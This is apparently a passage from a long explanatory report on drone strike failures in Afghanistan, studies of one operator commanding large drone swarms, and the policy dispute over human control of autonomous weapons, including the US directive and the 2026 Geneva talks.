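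Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from the Kabul strike, which he called very unusual. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* says the failures raised questions about the methods behind the whole programme. Larry Lewis, in a study that Gregory cites, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft. Drones may have had different kinds of targets, so the ratio does not show that remote control was the reason, but it makes it hard to argue that long surveillance was protecting civilians especially well.

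### Would software have identified them correctly?

Supporters and opponents of automatic target identification can both cite these attacks. Supporters can argue that the errors were made by people who were afraid, in a hurry or keen to shoot, and that a computer is none of these. By 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin was arguing that a machine could avoid the human habit of fitting new information to an expected story.

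For that to have saved anyone, the civilians had to be visible in the video. In Kabul a child was visible, at least in the last two minutes, and software that drew a box around every person might have caught the child. In Uruzgan the women and children were mostly outside the picture. The software would also need to raise few enough false alarms that people took it seriously, and it would have to either warn someone who could stop the attack or stop it automatically. In Uruzgan, human analysts had already spotted children, but the crew played down the sighting, and they could have done the same with a warning from software.

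Software can detect a man, a car and a container in video, but judging whether the man is hostile is harder because a camera can't record intent. Someone still has to make that judgment, and software trained on analysts' past decisions would also reproduce their assumptions.

Supporters of the opposite view expect software to turn the same blurred video and intercepted messages into a verdict that looks more certain than the evidence justifies. This is likely if people defer to the software, as the Patriot crew did when their computer labelled a British Tornado jet a missile. It need not happen if the software reports its uncertainty accurately and people treat its output as one piece of evidence among others.

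The same view also depends on human doubt being worth keeping, and the Uruzgan strike offers evidence for and against this. The gunship was ready to fire at 5.14, but the ground commander's doubts delayed the attack by more than three hours. A weapon programmed to attack armed men approaching US troops might have fired immediately. However, the delay saved nobody, because the information that should have reached the commander in that time did not. These two cases cannot show how often doubt saves people, since attacks that are called off are rarely investigated.

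A much simpler kind of automation might have helped more in Uruzgan. The convoy was 5.5 kilometres from Khod at the start and 15 when the helicopters attacked. A display of that distance, with an arrow to show whether it was growing, would have shown that the colonel at Bagram was wrong about the convoy's direction. He had not looked at a map and had missed the direction marker on the video. The pilot could also have given Khod the distance without anyone having to judge who was in the vehicles.

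### What changed afterwards

After Uruzgan, McChrystal ordered more demanding training before deployment, standard terminology, a mobile team to train command posts, and new Air Force guidance on using drones. He also agreed to drop the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply an enemy. The crew had used it for nearly everyone they saw. The journalist Nick Turse found the term still in use in 2013. In November 2011 a later commander, General John Allen, told his troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian unless it was apparent that they were not.

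It is hard to tell how much these orders achieved. Civilian casualties caused by US and allied forces fell by 28 per cent in the year after July 2009, but that year followed an earlier directive from McChrystal and includes the Uruzgan attack. The orders also covered only one campaign, whose combat mission ended in 2014. From about then, the military more often used quicker, less formal assessments of civilian deaths instead of investigations like the one McHale led.

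Said's recommendations after the Kabul strike included measures against confirmation bias, such as placing someone with the strike team to challenge its conclusions. He left discipline to the chain of command, and in December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

In August 2022 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, published a larger reform, a plan to reduce civilian harm in all US operations. It created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, put specialists in military headquarters, and called for steps to reduce mistaken identification, including by countering confirmation bias. In December 2023 the Pentagon turned much of the plan into standing policy. In March 2025, under a new secretary, Pete Hegseth, news organisations reported that the Pentagon intended to close both the centre and the office that oversaw the policy. Congress had written the centre into law in 2022,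 so Hegseth could cut its staff but needed new legislation to abolish it. At the start of 2026 the reforms still had a legal basis but little support within the Pentagon.

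## One operator with many drones: trials, war and civil rules, 2017 to 2026

In Uruzgan, dozens of people watched three vehicles through one drone and still misjudged what they saw. Armed forces and delivery companies now want to reverse that ratio by putting one person in charge of dozens of drones. This requires changing the operator's job rather than just adding screens, because one person can look at only one screen at a time.

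### Orders for a group

An operator who supervises separate drones gives each one its own route or target, while an operator who commands a swarm gives orders to the whole group, such as to search certain streets, starting with the school, and to stay out of the eastern half of town. Software decides which drone goes where and reassigns the work when a battery runs low or a drone crashes. The OPS-USERS simulator was a small early version of this, in which four vehicles bid for tasks and the operator could not choose which vehicle did each one.

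*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes one way for an operator to direct a swarm. The operator marks the important areas on a tablet to make a map of priorities. The drones tell one another where they have been, and each keeps steering so that the time the swarm spends in each place comes to match the map. Suppose five drones have ten minutes, or 50 drone-minutes, and the operator wants 60 per cent of the time spent on a market, 30 per cent on a road and 10 per cent on some fields. If the market has already had 20 of the first 25 drone-minutes, it should get only ten of the next 25, so some of the drones leave for the road and the fields without the operator telling them to. The researchers expected this to free the operator's attention but had not yet tested that.

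Fan-out stops being a useful measure here because it assumes that each vehicle needs its own share of the operator's time. If one 30-second order keeps ten drones busy for ten minutes, each drone has taken up three seconds of the operator's time, and the original formula gives a fan-out of 201, which is not credible. The operator's work now depends on how many orders the mission needs and how often something goes wrong, and neither necessarily grows in proportion to the number of drones.

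Some experiments support this. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) describes a test of two ways to control a foraging swarm. The number of instructions and the operator's workload did not change significantly with the size of the swarm. Early fan-out tests found that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, but *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that for some tasks it does not level off. These tasks are fairly simple, though, and much more can go wrong with a swarm in a real town.

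### A hundred robots in a mock town

The largest test of swarm command with published workload data came from OFFSET, a programme of the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Teams used swarms of small ground robots and drones to search military training towns for hidden targets. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

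The swarm commander wore a virtual reality headset and stood over a three-dimensional model of the town, with no direct view of the real one. The robots were cheap, at roughly $750 to $3,900 each. A mission went like this:

1. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan in phases. The first phase usually sent drones and ground robots to look at the outsides of buildings.
2. The commander started each phase with a signal, and the vehicles planned their own routes.
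3. When a vehicle found something, an icon appeared on the model.
4. The commander responded by choosing a tactic from a menu, such as surveying a building. The software could pick suitable vehicles nearby, or the commander could choose them one by one.
5. Drones with low batteries flew home, and others could take over their tasks.

Two people took turns as commander. Both had worked on the project since 2017, helped to develop the system and used it for several hours every week. They were about the best operators the system could have had, so their results show what is possible rather than what a newly trained soldier would manage.

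The commander alone gave orders to the swarm, but colleagues changed the batteries, watched for safety problems, ran the software that passed on the commander's orders, and walked through the launch area with a device that revived vehicles the simulated enemy had disabled. The "single human" in the title refers only to the commander.

The commander deployed more than 100 vehicles on 16 November, but they were not all active at once, because a drone's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the simulated enemy disabled many vehicles soon after launch. The team set out 91 real vehicles that day, when important visitors came to watch. The commander launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. With 30 simulated vehicles added later, the number of different vehicles deployed reached 103.

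### How the researchers estimated workload

The researchers used sensors to estimate the commander's workload because stopping the commander mid-mission to fill in a long questionnaire was impractical. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these signals into an estimate of overall workload from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate different kinds of workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

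The researchers obtained 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts, or about 17 hours. Of these, 377 (3.1 per cent) were at or above the overload threshold, equivalent to 31 minutes. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and the longest unbroken spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. No estimate was low enough to count as underload.

These figures are less precise than they look. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. The estimate could therefore barely reflect the effect of having more vehicles to look at, which is probably the main way a larger swarm makes the job harder. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Speech data were also missing for several shifts.

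Stress, however, may have pushed the estimates up. On the visitors' day, the software twice put the commander's physical workload above 60 when the commander was moving far too little to explain it. Adams and colleagues attribute this to stress and fatigue, which also raise heart rate and breathing. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the software's estimates averaged 47. The true share of time in overload could therefore be well above or below 3 per cent.

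### What caused the overload

The timing of the overload is more informative than the total, and it doesn't closely follow the number of vehicles. The table shows the three shifts with the highest share of overload, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Shift | Vehicles | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 pm | 26, all simulated | 9.5% |
| 16 November, 10 am (visitors' day) | 91 real, later 30 simulated | 7.7% |
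| 17 November, noon | Varied, with up to 125 simulated | 6.1% |

The worst shift by this measure had the smallest swarm of the three and took place in a hotel conference room because of rain. The paper does not explain that result, though it describes the other two shifts minute by minute.

On the visitors' day, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible at the start, and they got in one another's way. Commanders normally wait for the vehicles to sort this out themselves, but with an audience watching, this one began issuing orders to clear the jams and keep the swarm moving. More than half of the day's overload came in those first 35 minutes, when 16 per cent of the estimates were over the threshold. After the visitors left, the share fell to under 5 per cent. The day's longest spell of overload, over three and a half minutes, came later, while the commander tried to work out which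 vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

The next day the radio network kept failing. The spell of four minutes and 15 seconds came while the team was restarting the system with just 30 simulated vehicles and the commander's orders were not going through. Half an hour later the commander was controlling more than 100 simulated vehicles, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. Workload rose again when the team switched back to real drones and some of them began to fall, probably because of the wind. The commander could not call the others back until the system was receiving their positions again.

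The commanders' accounts fit this pattern. Both said choosing vehicles one by one was hard work. One recalled having to pick out only the simulated drones from a crowded launch area, knowing that a mistake could endanger the people standing there. The same commander felt overloaded when the position data fell half a minute or more behind, and said, "We were flying blind." Both also said it took effort to answer colleagues while wearing the headset.

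Swarm command therefore seems to work as intended as long as the software assigns tasks reliably. When it doesn't, the commander has to deal with vehicles one at a time, as in the older kind of supervision, but with a hundred of them. A more reliable network would probably reduce overload more than a smaller swarm would.

Adding a second commander was less clearly helpful. On the last day, two commanders split the town and deployed 110 vehicles between them. One thought this lowered the workload, but the other thought the workload rose because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing and work out whose orders had caused what. Only the first wore the sensors, and that commander's workload estimates stayed in the normal range.

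The trials also left out target recognition, one of the hardest parts of a military mission. Printed tags stood in for bombs, enemy fighters and civilians. When a camera read a tag, the software looked up its number and displayed the right icon. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the vehicles often lost contact. Adams and colleagues accept that a system that made recognition errors might add to the commander's workload. They measured workload but not how many tags the swarm missed.

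### When the swarm changes size

At Fort Campbell, the number of active vehicles rose and fell sharply as batteries ran out and the enemy disabled robots. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect a person watching. Participants saw seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours moving across a map. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to say what colour it was, then rate their workload from 1 to 7.

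The researchers ran two online studies. In one, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. In the other, 18 people saw 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16.

After a small increase in swarm size, people tended to rate their workload the same as or lower than when the swarm had been that size all along. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort had stayed with them. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. With changes of eight drones or more, the effect on workload faded, but people became less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases.

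Hunt and colleagues conclude that large changes "shock" people and reset their sense of workload. This fits their hypothesis only on a generous reading, because they had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, and the differences shrank instead. They also suggest that designers might use large changes on purpose to clear the leftover workload. This seems unwise for increases, since large increases came with more mistakes in the same data. The paper reports no tests of statistical significance, so all of these patterns could be partly due to chance.

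The task is also very different from commanding a swarm. The researchers say that software could usually report a missing drone, and that a real operator would spend more time giving orders and solving unfamiliar problems. But the advice to add drones a few at a time is easy to follow, and it would have suited the visitors' day at Fort Campbell, where the jams began when the commander launched everything at once.

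### Fifteen drones on a virtual table

A better display might help an operator follow more drones. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for inspecting buildings. The pilot wears a mixed-reality headset that shows a three-dimensional model of the site while leaving the real room visible. The drones follow inspection routes automatically, and the pilot can zoom in on one, reroute it or fly it by hand while the others carry on.

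Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, each flew three seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. They had to cover as many of the 532 inspection points on five buildings as possible and deal with drones that lost their satellite position or nearly collided. The researchers froze each mission three times to test the pilots' awareness of its progress and of the state of the drones. The totals in the table's second row are calculated from the average per drone.

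| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of the mission (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones effectively while keeping their awareness. But in the table, most of the loss of awareness about the drones' condition, the kind of awareness that matters for safety, had already happened at ten drones. Work per drone fell at 15 drones, but perhaps only because the fleet had covered about nine-tenths of the points and had less left to inspect.

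With five drones, the pilots had time to improve the plan, for example by having the smaller buildings finished early, but with 15 they mostly left the automation alone and responded to alerts. One pilot described repeatedly going through a mental checklist of coverage, warnings and batteries. The same pilot said five drones would be comfortable in the real world, ten would be "pushing it" and 15 was for the simulator only.

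The results differ so much from those for a swarm of 100 because each drone in FleetScape could develop its own fault that needed the pilot. Larger fleets had more of these faults, so the work grew with the number of drones. Two of the pilots asked for a way to control drones in groups, such as one group per building, which would bring the system closer to swarm command. The study can't show how much the display helped, because nobody did the same missions with an ordinary display.

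### Launched, supervised or checked

A claim that one person controlled 100 drones can refer to the number they launched, the number they supervised, or the number whose targets a person checked before an attack, which is usually the smallest. Supervising means knowing roughly what each drone or group is doing and being able to correct it. At Fort Campbell, the commander deployed 103 vehicles on the visitors' day and supervised a smaller, changing number of them. Nobody had to check targets on video, because the tags identified them.

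In Ukraine the ratio has often been reversed, with a crew of up to six people operating one small attack drone. One flies it by video, while others may navigate, prepare the explosive, look after the antennas or drive. Better autopilots do little to shrink such a crew because much of its work is on the ground.

Jamming has pushed these drones towards automation more than any shortage of pilots has. The radio link tends to fail close to the target, so some drones make the final approach automatically. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and the drone steers itself towards it even if the picture disappears. A person has checked the target, but nobody can call the drone back once the link is lost. Ukrainian forces have also used swarms under one operator, though these are far smaller than the swarms in DARPA's trials.

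The United States is moving in the same direction. In early 2026 its military announced a live-fire test with three drones. Its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme is meant to produce software that lets a commander direct many uncrewed vehicles by stating goals in plain language. Commanders could then give orders faster, but checking targets would take just as long, and they would also have to confirm that the software had interpreted each order correctly.

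Chinese claims that one operator can control 96 or 200 drones are unverified. They could well be true if "control" means launching drones and steering them as a group, since the OFFSET trials came close to the lower number with cheap equipment in 2021. They are much harder to believe if it includes checking targets. At ten seconds per target, an operator would need 16 minutes to check one target for each of 96 drones, and 33 minutes for 200. The drones at Fort Campbell would have run out of battery before the operator finished. In an attack on that scale, either most of the drones have no separate target or nobody checks every target.

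### Civil rules and delivery drones

Civil aviation authorities worry instead that a drone will hit another aircraft or someone on the ground. The ordinary US rules for small drones allow a pilot to fly only one at a time and require the drone to stay within sight. The FAA can waive both limits, which is how one operator can run a light show with hundreds of drones. In August 2025 it proposed separate rules for routine flights beyond sight, which would shift some responsibility from the individual pilot to the company.

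Delivery companies that want one pilot to oversee several drones have relied on individual approvals with safety conditions. These conditions matter at least as much as the number of drones per pilot, because a pilot who has to rescue drones one by one can manage far fewer than one who only watches the sky around them. Julie Adams, who led the OFFSET workload study, argues that delivery makes business sense only if one person can be responsible for very large numbers of drones. In a statement quoted in The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, she called her swarm results a first step towards the data this would need, not "a final solution".

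She then tested the idea with the delivery company Wing. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had six of the company's pilots supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas. Each pilot did one hour with about 30 drones in the air and another with a larger fleet, which averaged 90 drones in the first week of the study and 62 in the second. The researchers could not explain the difference. During each hour, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, then two more did, and finally the weather turned bad. The pilots had to watch the aircraft and pause the whole operation when the weather changed.

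The researchers also modelled the pilots' workload, using the average number of drones in the air during the sessions. In their formula, each extra drone adds less than the one before:

workload = *a* × (1 + 0.5 × ln *n*),

where *a* is the workload of watching one drone and *n* is the number of drones. For 30 drones this gives 2.7 times the workload of one, and for 90 drones 3.25 times. Tripling the fleet therefore adds only about 20 per cent, because people can scan a crowded screen more efficiently than they can look at each drone in turn.

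With the other tasks included, the model still predicted average workloads of 78 for the small fleet and 92 for the large one, far above the overload threshold of 60. But the workload estimates from the pilots' body sensors generally stayed in the normal range, and fleet size made no significant difference. The pilots also showed good awareness of the situation. Adams and colleagues say that these results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse.

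That goes too far, because a trial with six pilots could easily miss a moderate effect. All of them did the busier hour second, after practising on the easier one. The questions about awareness were not very demanding. Two of the three asked whether the pilot expected the system's status to change soon, and for the first 50 minutes the right answer was always no.

In the Wing study, the number of problems did not grow with the number of drones. The pilot faced three other aircraft and one change in the weather whether overseeing 30 drones or 90, and none of the planned events required the pilot to fix a faulty drone. In FleetScape, where faults increased with the number of drones, awareness was lower with ten drones than with five. The Wing result is good evidence only that a pilot can oversee many drones if the drones handle their own faults and the pilot's main response to danger is to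 pause them all. An armed swarm rarely has such a simple safe response, since each target may need a different decision.

Even in this favourable setting, the pilots were slow to notice bad weather when nobody pointed it out to them. It appeared as a changed line of code in a text report in the corner of one screen. The pilots knew roughly when a new report was due but often took some time to see it. A few had still not paused the deliveries when the researchers asked about the system's status more than two minutes later. Wing's pilots normally use other weather displays, which the researchers could not alter for the test, so the delay may be shorter in real operations. But a regulator deciding whether to allow 90 drones per pilot could reasonably ask for an alarm that sounds when the weather changes, or for a system that pauses takeoffs without waiting for the pilot.

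## What counts as human control of a weapon: the dispute since 2012

Governments disagree about how close to an attack a person's decision must come, and how much that person must know when making it, for a weapon to count as under human control. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, but a person still decides to send it out, and usually where. A pilot who oversees 90 delivery drones can pause them all if something looks wrong, but if the drones carried weapons and chose their own targets, governments would disagree about whether that pilot controlled them.

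### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) was one of the first national policies on autonomous weapons. It required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text and kept the phrase.

The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, as the table shows. The table's illustrative examples do not come from the directive.

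| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, though the weapon may find, track and home in on it | A drone that steers itself into a truck its pilot has marked |
| Autonomous, supervised by an operator | The weapon, but the operator can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" | A Patriot battery in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon | A munition that searches an area for enemy radars and cannot be called back |

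A weapon that works by consent is therefore semi-autonomous, and one that works by exception is autonomous. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if the operator selects a specific group of targets, such as four tanks on a certain road. An order to attack any tank of a given model makes the weapon autonomous, because the weapon selects the tanks.

The US government explained the word "appropriate" in a 2018 paper for UN talks on these weapons. It argued that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting, and that people need not control the weapon by hand as long as they decide how, when, where and why to use it. On this reading, a commander who sends a munition to hunt radars in a valley for an hour has exercised judgement over every attack it makes, including any on a radar that nobody knew was there.

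Most of the directive's safeguards come before that order. Developers have to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The weapon has to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or ask the operator. Operators need training, a display that separates their own tasks from the weapon's, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before full development, and three must approve them again before forces receive them.

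The main exemption from this senior approval is for supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are very fast or too numerous to handle one by one, provided the systems target equipment rather than people. A new Patriot would seem to qualify, although a Patriot in automatic mode shot down the F/A-18 in 2003. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

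An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change". The revision clarified which weapons need senior approval and required any use of AI to follow the department's ethical principles. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the government had based its position at the UN on the phrase about human judgement, so changing it would have been very significant.

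Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Pentagon's revised directive a missed opportunity to clarify the phrase "appropriate levels", and the Arms Control Association also complained that the new text left it undefined. The directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

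There is a reasonable case for flexible wording, since a rule strict enough for a drone over a city might make it impossible to defend a ship. But flexible wording also makes the standard hard to fail, because the officials who review a weapon decide what level of judgement is appropriate for it. The directive gives no example of a weapon that would not meet the standard.

### New orders in 2026

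In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. According to the doctrine, a person initiates actions in current systems, while in future systems AI would initiate them and a person would monitor. It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice. But the directive does not require that practice, so the Pentagon could change it without breaking its own rules.

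On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A weapon that works by exception could meet that definition. The memorandum holds commanders accountable for lawful use but does not repeat the directive's phrase about human judgement. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update could bring a major change in policy.

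The deadline was 3 September. No new text seems to have been published by the end of November, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to US policy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare, which is meant to deal with a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with the technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

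The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company supplying AI can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system that US forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The Pentagon was already in such a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he accepted the weapons might one day be important for national defence. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and blacklisted the company. C4ISRNET reported in the autumn that a US appeals court had upheld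 the blacklisting.

The two sides disagreed about who should judge whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon. An elected government can reasonably object to a supplier having a veto over military operations. But the developer may know more than anyone else about how its model fails, and the Pentagon will need that knowledge whoever makes the decision.

### Conditions for meaningful control

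Article 36, a British campaign group, put forward the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted to rule out arrangements in which a person is formally in charge but has no real influence on the attack, such as an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The phrase has no agreed definition, but proposals usually include four conditions:

- **Knowledge.** The person who orders the attack has to know what the weapon will treat as a target, how it can fail, and who else is likely to be in the area.
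- **Time to intervene.** Someone has to be able to notice a mistake and stop the weapon before it strikes.
- **Limits on place and duration.** The weapon may operate only in an area, and for a period, that the person can realistically assess beforehand.
- **Accountability.** A particular person has to answer for the decision, under a command structure and a legal system that can hold them to it.

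The limits on place and duration matter because knowledge goes out of date. Suppose a commander checks some farmland at noon, sees only military trucks, and sends a drone that may attack any truck there. Civilian trucks appear at random, one every 20 minutes on average. The chance that at least one appears in the first *t* minutes is

chance = 1 − e^(−*t*/20).

The risk is about 10 per cent for a two-minute search, 39 per cent for ten minutes and 95 per cent for an hour. If the trucks are equally likely to appear anywhere, halving the area reduces the risk as much as halving the time. Even without approving the target, a commander can therefore have a good idea of what a drone will hit during a two-minute search, but hardly any idea of what it will hit during an hour-long one.

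The conditions can partly make up for one another. Human intervention is essential in a long search but less necessary in a short search of a small area. This is sensible, but it makes "meaningful" a judgement of degree, much like "appropriate", though its advocates have at least specified what to judge.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has turned these ideas into more definite rules. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or are designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. These weapons could operate only where there are no civilians, and people would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

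The legal argument for this is that the user may not know enough to comply with the law of war. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person using an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. Nobody can weigh the harm to civilians against the military value of a target without knowing roughly what the target is and who is near it.

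Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, began in 2013 by calling for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. It now wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict others, which is closer to the Red Cross's position. Neither organisation's proposal would require a person to approve every shot at an incoming missile.

The Red Cross and the coalition therefore disagree with US policy most clearly about attacks on people. The directive's exemption for defensive systems does not cover a weapon that selects people as targets, so the United States can use one only if senior officials approve it. The Red Cross and the coalition would ban such a weapon however well it performed in tests.

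### A drone that chose its own target

A test in Sweden shows how these definitions differ in practice. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that a Swedish drone had selected a target and bombed it, using a map drawn by a person. If such a drone were used in war, a person would draw the area and the drone would choose what to attack inside it.

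| Standard | Would drawing the area be enough? |
|---|---|
| Management by consent | No, because nobody approved the target |
| US directive | It could be, but the drone would count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval |
| Red Cross | Only in part. There would also have to be limits on time and targets, no civilians present, and someone able to stop the drone. It could not be designed to attack people |
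| Stop Killer Robots | No if the drone targeted people. Otherwise it would depend on whether a person could meaningfully control it |

Supporters of the drone could say that the person who drew the map chose where force would be used, much as an artillery officer does. The comparison is fair if the area contains one column of tanks and the drone has five minutes to find it, but much weaker if the area contains a village and the drone can wait there all afternoon. An artillery officer usually knows what the shells are meant to hit, whereas the person who drew the map might learn the drone's target only after the strike.

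The more useful questions are how large the area was, how long the drone could search it, what it was programmed to attack and whether anyone could call it back. Asking whether there was a "human in the loop" does not settle the matter, because a person did something essential in both cases.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

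Its Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Before it met, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules, but not on whether the rules should be legally binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

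Delegates spent much of the last night arguing over a few words and finished after 4 am on 21 November. Diplomats told reporters that Russian objections to the procedure had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled earlier in the week, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an "instrument", which could be anything from a treaty protocol to voluntary rules, and to recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the possibility of a binding agreement "is still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one, and pointed out that the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument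 in a UN General Assembly committee.

Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Jamming has pushed Ukraine towards more autonomous drones, so its position suggests that a country can depend on such drones and still see an advantage in common limits, particularly if they also bind its enemy.

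Some observers and former military officials now say states should be ready to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could block the result. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties have many members, but the United States and Russia never joined either. An autonomous weapons treaty made the same way could leave out some of the countries most likely to build such weapons, while setting a standard for the rest.

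### Cummings on the moral buffer

Eight years before the first US directive, Cummings warned in *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004) that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances the operator, physically and emotionally, from the people the weapon will kill. If the computer also recommends the attack, the operator may feel that the decision belongs to the machine.

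Cummings drew on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person dangerous electric shocks on an experimenter's orders. About two-thirds continued to the highest voltage when the victim was in another room, but 30 per cent did when they had to hold his hand against a metal plate to deliver the shock. Distance made it easier to obey, and Cummings thought a computer screen could have a similar effect.

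This was an argument from analogy, since nobody can run such an experiment with real attacks. The analogy fits some displays better than others. A Predator crew may watch a man with his family for days and then see him die in close-up, which few bomber pilots do. The buffer is probably stronger for someone who moves icons around a map, as operators do in her Tomahawk simulator and swarm commanders do in a headset.

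If she is right, putting a person at a screen does not guarantee human control. The operator can have full legal authority to stop an attack, enough time and good information, and still not feel that the decision is theirs. Designers may be able to reduce this problem by showing the operator what is likely to happen to people near a target, but they can also make it worse unintentionally.

### Her case for certification

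In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Cummings asked which tasks computers could be trusted with. Computers can outperform people at tasks that depend on practised skill or fixed rules, such as holding a course. She judged people to be better at tasks that involve uncertainty and require knowledge and judgement, as many decisions about targets do.

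She doubted that a ban on military use of autonomous technology would be practical, because companies might sell equivalent or better technology commercially. She was more worried that defence companies might lack the ability to develop and test safe, controllable autonomous weapons, because car makers and technology companies were spending far more and hiring the best engineers.

Testing became central to her position in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), where she proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control. People react slowly, tire, and make poor decisions under pressure. Requiring a person to be in control at the moment of attack may therefore add someone to blame without making the attack more accurate. She wanted people to make the strategic decisions and to certify a weapon for use only after rigorous testing had shown that it could do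 its job properly.

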